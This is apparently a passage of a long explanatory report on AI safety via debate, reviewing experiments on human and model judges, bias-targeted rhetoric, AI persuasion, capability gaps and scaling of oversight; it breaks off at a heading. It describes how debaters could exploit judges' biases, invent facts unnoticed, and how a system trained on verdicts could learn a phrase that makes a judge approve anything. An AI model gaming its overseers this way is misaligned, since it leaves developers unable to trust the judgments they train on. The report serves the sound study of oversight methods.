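Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models that were weaker than the debaters. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models changed by three points or less. All three small open models lost accuracy, and the loss was significant for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of Gemma's loss came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

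The contrast with people is partly due to the judges' different starting accuracies. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned about 11% of its right answers after debate, the same share as the human judges. It corrected 18% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for people, but it also had far fewer wrong answers to correct. Even a judge who changed answers at the human rates would fall from 85% accuracy to about 81%. At those rates, debate helps only judges who begin below about 77%. The rates would probably change with the judge's knowledge, since someone who knows a topic well should be harder to mislead.

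To give the models more mistakes to correct, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered their average accuracy before the debate to a little over 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve. Its accuracy rose slightly when it was told to hold the true belief and fell slightly when it was told to hold the false one. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore broader than its results.

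Even these tests aren't a close match for the human experiment. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, whereas a person who did so was unconvinced. Khan and colleagues had also found that people judged debates more accurately than AI models did, at 88% against 76% for GPT-4-Turbo. But the models in their experiment gained a great deal from debate, because they couldn't have known the answers in advance.

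### Which differences could explain the conflict

| Study | Information gap | Baseline that debate beat | Baseline that debate did not beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Partial: judges had 90 seconds with the story | The story alone, by a few points | The story with the same quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Partial: judges had five minutes with the story | None | The story with the same quotations |
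| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Yes: only debaters saw the story | Consultancy | None tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Yes: only debaters saw the story | None | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes: only debaters saw the story | Direct questions without the story, and consultancy | None tested |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | No hidden text, but debaters knew more about the topics | The judges' own earlier answers | Consultancy, on final accuracy alone |

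Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict. Parrish and colleagues gave the quotations to both groups of judges, so they measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues compared judges who had quotations and arguments with judges who had neither. They also tested quotations alone, though with an AI judge, and the result agrees with those from 2022. In both cases the quotations helped and the arguments didn't improve on them. What people gained from debates about hidden stories may have come mostly from the quotations the debaters picked, and much less from their arguments.

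Judges who can look things up also have less to gain from a debate. Judges in the two-turn study, who had the story and the quotations, were right about 75% of the time without a debate, compared with 60% for those in the 2024 experiment who knew nothing of the story. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges.

Debate length is a less likely explanation. Rebuttals made no difference in a follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, who had hoped that more exchanges would help. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds for AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two. The debaters' skill probably mattered more. With AI debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy in 2023 but a ten-point advantage in 2024, after the researchers had moved to a newer model and selected its most persuasive arguments. The later experiments also kept only questions that everyone who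 had read the whole story answered correctly, which would have removed many questions about interpretation.

Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit an explanation based only on quotations, because its debaters had none to offer and people's answers still improved. But the judges did lack information. A debater who mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 gave them a fact that settled the question, if they believed it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge doesn't know, and less when it has to overturn something the judge believes.

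Unlike all the later studies, the two from 2022 gave judges the same time limit with and without the arguments, which is an advantage for a developer deciding how to use raters' time. In the 2024 and 2026 experiments, the people who answered directly had no document or search engine, and they didn't spend the minutes that other judges spent reading a debate. Nobody has yet compared how well a person answers after a debate between strong AI systems with how well the same person answers after spending the same time looking for the answer.

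## How judges' biases affect debates, and whether judges can be improved

The debaters in the experiments so far tried to win, but nobody told them to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. Training would reward them for finding such weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetoric aimed at a known human bias.

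### Detective stories with slanted arguments

Liu and colleagues staged debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious. The judges hadn't read the story. They read three speeches from each side, which presented the facts that favoured it, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

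The researchers then had an AI system rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to appeal to one of four biases:

- *anchoring*, which is giving too much weight to the first information received
- *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer arguments
- *fallacy oversight*, which is failing to notice faulty logic
- *pro-jargon bias*, which is mistaking technical language for expertise.

In some debates the researchers rewrote the speeches accusing the culprit, and in others those accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. There were 68 debates, including four unaltered ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

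On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the verdicts would have won about 59% after rewriting. The estimated effect was 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant alone, and the study was too small to show whether the four effects differ.

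Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their influence on AI models. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Rhetoric that hadn't passed this test might sway people less.

The opponent also never pointed out the faulty logic or padding in the rewritten speeches, because its own speeches were left exactly as they were in the unaltered debate. This isolates the effect of the rhetoric, but it removes the protection that debate is supposed to provide. An opponent who could reply might have reduced the effect.

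The judges rarely noticed the manipulation. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly named the biased side and 11% correctly named the type of bias. Judges who correctly named the biased side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may discount an argument once they recognise the bias. Alternatively, judges may be more willing to call a side biased after rejecting it.

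Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same order in all its versions, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder. If the two groups were about the same size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall.

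No group answered without a debate, so that figure doesn't show whether the debates helped or harmed the judges. It also doesn't show that direct questioning would have been safer, since an AI system can pad a direct answer or fill it with jargon too.

### When a small shift changes the result

A shift of 8.6 points leaves most judges' verdicts unchanged. Its effect on what a system learns depends on how evenly judges are divided. If 70% of people would side with the truth and rhetoric for the false side reduces this to about 61%, a majority of 101 independent judges would still be right about 99% of the time. If only 55% would have sided with the truth, the same shift reduces this to about 46%, and the majority's accuracy falls from about 84% to 23%. Training on many verdicts could likewise turn a modest bias into a consistent preference for the wrong side.

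The effect might cancel out if both debaters learned the same rhetoric, but only if it helped true arguments as much as false ones. Liu and colleagues gave the rhetoric to one side at a time.

In the worst case, the effect could be much larger than 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues chose four biases from published research and told the debaters which one to target. A trained debater could combine several tactics, or learn which one works best on each question. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to such rhetoric, but it doesn't show how often training would produce it.

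### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Debate might also have trouble with judges who already hold strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They judged claims that researchers had already checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim, citing sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. Other sessions used consultancy.

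| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The gains reported in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's leads over consultancy. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. The lead among mainstream judges was large partly because consultants made them less accurate.

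When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. An opposing debater seems to have prevented many of these errors, as mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

These results are encouraging for the average judge, but they are a weak test of bias. The sceptics started only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general views hardly affected their answers to these claims. In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, where a false general belief directly implied the wrong answer, most of the judges who held that belief were still wrong after the debate.

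Mistakes may also be harder to correct when judges are confident in them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it after a debate 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, but only 33.3% of the time if it was high.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. Telling the debaters about the judge's background made little difference to accuracy, which was 78.5% when they knew it and 77.3% when they didn't. But the debaters had not trained against these judges, so they had no chance to learn which arguments would mislead them.

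### How persuasive AI systems are without an opponent

Current AI systems can persuade people better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

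The advantage also extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

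People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. A developer therefore can't rely on judges to become suspicious when an AI system invents facts.

These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued the other side. Most were about policy opinions, so they showed how far people's views moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. They suggest that an average judge is vulnerable to one persuasive system, but they don't show how much an opponent would help. An opponent with 37 claims to answer could easily run out of space.

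The AI systems in these experiments followed instructions to persuade by providing information, and had not been trained on these participants' reactions. Systems trained to win over particular judges might be even more persuasive. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the average effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't help much in training, because the judge gives a verdict right after the debate.

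### Looking for superjudges

If ordinary judges are too easy to mislead, developers could look for better ones. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests copying the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who forecast world events. Some amateurs were consistently more accurate than their peers and many professionals. These *superforecasters* kept their advantage for years and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Practice and teamwork improved their forecasts. Among forecasters in general, a short course on probability still improved accuracy a year or two later.

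Irving and Askell hope that similar research could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time. Expertise in a subject might not be enough, since political experts have sometimes forecast worse than non-experts. The ability to evaluate arguments may be a separate skill. If so, it might carry over to subjects the judge knows little about, but they leave this as a question for experiments.

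The analogy has two weaknesses. First, researchers can measure forecasting skill on the questions they care about because the outcomes eventually become known, but they can't measure judges this way because the questions that developers want debate to settle have no known answers. Second, a judge who agrees with other judges might be accurate or might share their bias. In the detective experiment, selecting judges for agreement with the majority would tend to remove some judges who had noticed the manipulation.

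The other weakness of comparing judges to forecasters is that debaters learn to persuade whichever judges they face, whereas world events don't adapt to the forecaster. A judge's accuracy in ordinary debates may therefore be a poor predictor of how training will turn out. Irving and Askell want experiments to measure whether honesty is the *winning* strategy, using debaters who have practised against the judge. A test of superjudges would need such debaters too.

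Training judges to focus on better evidence may also help. Among the 242 participants in the detective experiment who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But physical clues may have happened to solve these particular stories, and the judges chose for themselves what to focus on. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that have judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. Similar checklists have been proposed for judges in court.

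These improvements would help direct questioning too. A person who checks evidence carefully should be better at both comparing two answers and judging a debate, and Irving and Askell say most of their questions about judges apply to any method that learns from people. Better judges therefore strengthen the case for debate over direct questioning only if they gain more from hearing arguments than ordinary judges do.

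### Keeping only confident verdicts

Another option is to keep the same judges and discard the verdicts they are unsure about. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts that people gave after debates, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts rated at least 75, and 75.0% for those rated at least 85.

The stricter threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, so a developer would need about 360 debates to collect 100 verdicts that met it. Of every 100 original verdicts, it would keep about 21 right ones and 7 wrong ones, and discard 41 right ones and 32 wrong ones. It may also remove most of the verdicts on hard questions, where people need the most help.

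A quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong, and raising the threshold from 75 to 85 hardly changed that. If debaters earned rewards only from confident verdicts, they would also learn to make judges confident. In the COVID-19 study, judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so even after debate their stated confidence was only slightly more informative than always answering 50%.

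Developers could filter direct answers in the same way. They could also ask the judge directly first and hold a debate only if the judge is unsure. This would save time but leave confident mistakes uncorrected. In the October 2026 experiment, judges with low initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than confident judges, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Panels of judges

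Carro and colleagues also grouped people's verdicts into panels. A panel's majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for any of their human groups. Both increases were statistically significant.

Most of the increase came from the debate, not the voting. Individual verdicts in what appears to be the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. By the jury theorem, a majority of three such judges would be right about 67% of the time if their errors were independent. Majority voting may have fallen short of this because the judges shared some mistakes, but it could also be chance.

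When asked directly, before the debate, the same panels voted correctly less than half of the time, probably because so many of their members started with a false belief. Weighting votes by confidence added just under three points both before and after the debate, so here it helped direct answers as much as verdicts on debates. The debate itself helped more, because it made individual judges right more often than wrong.

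Discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their individual accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each judge discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, but the change was not significant.

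Experiments with AI judges suggest that discussion may fail partly because judges give in to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

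More varied panels did better. In panels of seven judges with different underlying models and assigned backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve any type of panel, which suggests that variety matters more than panel size, at least for AI judges.

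Varied panels of judges could also be harder to exploit. Suppose a misleading argument fools one person in three, and different people fall for different arguments. The argument would persuade a majority of an 11-person panel only about 12% of the time. But debaters would be rewarded more for finding arguments that fool most people, and a panel doesn't protect against those. Carro and colleagues say their results describe average cases, not the worst case, because the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for.

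### Changing what the judge reads

Developers can also change the arguments instead of the judges. They could limit the length of arguments, since the AI systems in the persuasion experiments lost their advantage over human experts when they had to write short, slow messages. To deal with the effects of speaking order, they could show each side first to half of the judges. Both measures would also work for direct questioning, where developers could limit the length of each answer and randomize the order of the two answers.

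Rules about style are harder to choose. Irving and Askell suggest that people may judge calm, factual statements better than emotional ones, but admit that the reverse could be true. A rule against jargon would have excluded one of the tactics in the detective experiment, but it could also make a technical argument less precise.

Unlike direct questioning, debate includes an opponent who can tell the judge about the manipulation. Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' materials to test how much this helps. One group of judges would read the rewritten speeches with a new reply from the opponent, a second would read them with the old reply, and a third would see only the facts of the case and answer directly.

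## How wide a gap between judge and debaters each method tolerates

Researchers can't easily vary a human judge's ability in an experiment. To find out how weak a judge can be before debate stops helping, they use AI models as judges, because they can replace a small model with a larger one and keep everything else the same. Models are also cheaper than human judges. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

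Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over a judge. With an *information gap*, the debaters see evidence that the judge can't, as in the experiments with hidden stories. With a *capability gap*, the debaters are better at the task, whether or not they see more evidence. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that tests should also include capability gaps, because future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning as well as in what they have read.

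### Nine sets of questions and four judges

In the 2024 experiments, copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued 128 questions from each of nine sets. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. All four are now long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for comparing judges with one another.

Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Another five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without any article.

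| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better after debate | Worse after debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better after debate | Better after debate (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better after debate | No significant difference (p = .10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better after debate | Worse after debate |

Debate clearly helped most judges when there was an article they couldn't read. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article and answer directly. So a developer who can show the judge the evidence should do that before holding a debate about it.

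When no article was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 27 comparisons. Debate made no significant difference on the ninth set, which used questions with images that only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said the tests without a hidden article had produced no positive results for debate, and called this "a little bit disappointing".

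Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not take this into account. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater defending the wrong answer had interpreted it to suit that answer.

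### When the AI system chooses its own answer

In those comparisons, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also compared *open debate*, in which one debater defends its own answer and the other has to oppose it, with *open consultancy*, in which nobody opposes the system.

After open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. After open debate, they were much more likely to reject wrong answers, but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. On questions without a hidden article, the strongest judge was about as accurate after open consultancy as after open debate.

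Two methods can leave a judge almost equally accurate and still teach a system very different things. In the earlier made-up example, the consultant chooses the right answer 84% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its answers, right or wrong. If the same judge accepted 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones after debate, the judge would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 70% after consultancy. But only debate would give the system a reason to prefer the truth, because it would reward right answers more often than wrong ones, while consultancy rewards both equally often.

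### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The benefit of debate without an information gap is clearer with newer models, though only under certain conditions. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, all of which a computer can mark. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so neither copy had to argue against its own assessment.

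The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. For each kind of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. If 62.5% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 62.5% but a macro-F1 of about 38%, because the F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

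The last column of the next table shows how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with open consultancy. The columns before it show how often each model solved the tasks alone. A number such as 35B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
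|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains were statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, mostly because the judge then did better after consultancy.

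When debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the system to repeat the mistake.

The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which pairs gained. On code, the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solo success (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only the Qwen judge gained. The logic judges gained even though they were 32 and 50 points behind their debaters.

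Elasky and colleagues found that a different gap was more informative, namely how much better the critic was at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better. In the other two, the critic was no better, or better by less than a point, so the judge had almost nothing to learn from it.

The researchers also reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the others said. Judges in the successful pairs checked for themselves in at least 91% of the verdicts reviewed after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after a full debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's figure fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic led these judges to check less themselves, because they reported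 the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

Each successful judge ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's labels alone would have been about as good. The judge matters if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test that, because nobody had trained the critics to win or told them to mislead.

The experiment also covers only five pairs. In both failures, the critic lacked an advantage and the judge also stopped checking, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only one of these went wrong. A judge that never checks might do well with an excellent critic and badly with a deceptive one.

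### One critique instead of a debate

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges' scores did not measurably change. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one-round and three-round debates.

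This suggests a middle option between direct questioning and debate, in which an AI system gives an answer, a critic comments on it once, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge still answers a direct question but has help finding mistakes. This takes less time than a full debate, and the judge has only one short text to check. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

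A second opinion seems to work less well without criticism. On the programming problems, the judge heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and with the smaller pair it did worse.

The weakness of a single critique is that nobody answers it. In Irving and Askell's holiday example, the traveller would have wrongly given up on Bali if Blue had been unable to answer Red's objection about the passport. Rebuttals may have seemed unnecessary in these experiments because the critics were usually sincere and the judges could check the critics' objections against the problem. A critic rewarded for every answer it defeats would have more reason to invent objections, so the judge would have a greater need to hear a reply.

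Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test a critic before relying on it, to see whether it labels answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The test requires questions with known answers, so developers must assume that the critic also outperforms the judge on questions that nobody can mark.

### Success as the gap grows

The experiments described so far compared a handful of judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for a general trend by having 13 models act as both judges and debaters. Two copies of one model defended opposite answers over three rounds, and another model chose between them. The researchers rated each model's skill at judging and, separately, its skill at resisting the judge as a debater, both on the Elo scale that Khan and colleagues used. A judge whose rating equals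 the debaters' rating succeeds half the time.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings. Models with higher ratings were better judges in three of the four sets of questions. Debating strength stayed about the same as ratings rose, which the researchers had expected because a stronger model argues more convincingly for both sides at once.

Making the debaters stronger therefore didn't seem to make the judge less accurate, which is encouraging for debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when an article was hidden from the judge, and had little effect otherwise. The judge's own ability mattered most in these games.

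Engels and colleagues, however, estimate that debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time with a judge 400 points below the system it oversees. At that gap, Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger system's answer about 91% of the time. Picking a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so debate would hardly help. The estimate is this low even though it assumes the developer can put other models in between, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and choose the best number of steps.

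The 51.7% is a projection, because no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. The weakest model in the debates had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, a difference of 274 points. The projection assumes that the trends continue in a straight line beyond the models tested. Each set also contained only 20 questions. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, because its ratings come from asking people directly which answer they prefer, and people sometimes prefer a worse one.

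### Asking the two systems to agree

If a weak judge can't decide between two strong debaters, the debaters could try to settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, two AI systems that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either system may switch to the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and gives a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither system could change its answer.

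The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two leading models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models they judged.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| The judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
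| The stronger of the two systems alone | 64.6% |

Most of debate's apparent gain of about 30 points over direct questioning probably came from narrowing the options. The judge alone had to choose from the full list of answers, while the debates left two serious candidates. One of the two was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The debates themselves gave these judges almost no help in deciding which side to believe. Gemma-3-4B averaged about 47% after debates, slightly below chance.

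Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the judge contributed very little to this. The two systems ended in agreement on nearly all questions, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 reported cases of agreement. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the systems agreed on the correct answer. Trusting the stronger system would have done slightly better, but a developer would have to know which system was stronger.

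The method can therefore tolerate a very wide gap, but only by leaving the decision to the systems the judge is supposed to supervise. It assumes that both are trying to find the truth. Sometimes the system with the right answer gave it up, and both agreed on the wrong one. A forced debate would at least have kept an objection in front of the judge. With one of the two pairs of systems, the researchers also compared judges of different strengths. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6 points with the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points ahead with the stronger ones.

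### A threshold, a band or neither

According to Irving and Askell's threshold model, debate should hurt weak judges and help strong ones. The results support only the prediction about weak judges. The smallest judges, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, got little or nothing from debate in any of these studies when there was no hidden article. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, Qwen3-4B did no better than after consultancy, and Gemma-3-4B couldn't tell which of two debaters was right. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B also became much less accurate after debates.

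But the benefit doesn't keep growing as judges improve. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than when it answered alone. That result fits a pattern in which debate helps only judges of intermediate ability, who can follow the arguments but still have something to learn from them. The 2024 results for questions with nothing hidden from the judge look like this pattern, with GPT-3.5 as the intermediate judge. They rest on one modest gain, however, and the judges came from different model families, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

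The 2026 results make it unlikely that debate starts or stops helping at a fixed level of judge ability. A judge that could solve only one logic puzzle in eight gained 14 points from debate, while one that could solve more than half of the programming problems gained nothing. Comparing solo success on different tasks is a rough test, but the two pairs with nearly equal gaps on the same programming problems support the same conclusion. Whether debate helps seems to depend on what the critic can add for a particular judge on a particular task, and on whether the judge can check it.

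Direct questioning can tolerate some gap by itself, because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, models solved 60–74% of the tasks alone but were right 76–91% of the time when checking solutions. Adding a critic allows a wider gap only if the critic notices mistakes the judge would have missed.

### Why people may differ from model judges

The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved after debates, while the results for weaker models were mixed, so a model can't simply stand in for a person. Part of the difference may come from training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their models to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate an unfamiliar task. People have had much more practice at listening to two sides of an argument. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates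 before concluding that debate doesn't help them.

In all five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge and the debaters came from the same developer. Models from the same family may overlook the same mistakes if they learned from similar data, whereas a person may notice different ones. Model judges may also favour text from their own family. Kenton and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why the Gemini judges in their 2024 study rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would predict.

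A small model also tends to be worse than a large one at nearly everything, while people's abilities are more uneven. Someone who can't follow 200 lines of code may still see that a proposed experiment would be cruel or that a plan ignores how people behave. A single measure of the gap between models, such as an Elo rating, doesn't capture this unevenness. Debate might help a person a great deal on one question and not at all on another that is equally hard for an AI system.

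People may also be more or less willing than models to check what a critic says. A model can work through a program line by line in seconds, but a person with a few minutes per question would often have to trust the critic, unless the critic gave them something easy to test. On the programming problems, for example, a critic could name an input for which the program gives the wrong output, and a person could run the program to check.

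## What happens when AI systems are trained on the verdicts

Most experiments so far have tested judges on arguments from systems not trained to persuade them. Training changes the arguments, because a system learns to repeat whatever has won approval. Suppose a certain phrase makes a judge approve any solution, but only one solution in 1,000 contains it. In a test on existing solutions, the phrase lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if a system that can solve 60% of the problems trains on this judge's verdicts, it learns to use the phrase, because its solutions win approval every time with the phrase and only about 60% of the time without it. Once all its solutions contain the phrase, the judge approves everything and is right only 60% of the time.

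A critic trained at the same time might learn to warn the judge about the phrase, or it might find its own phrase that makes the judge reject any solution. Tests on untrained systems can't show which will happen. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their critics had not yet been trained to win.

### Answers that convince people but are wrong

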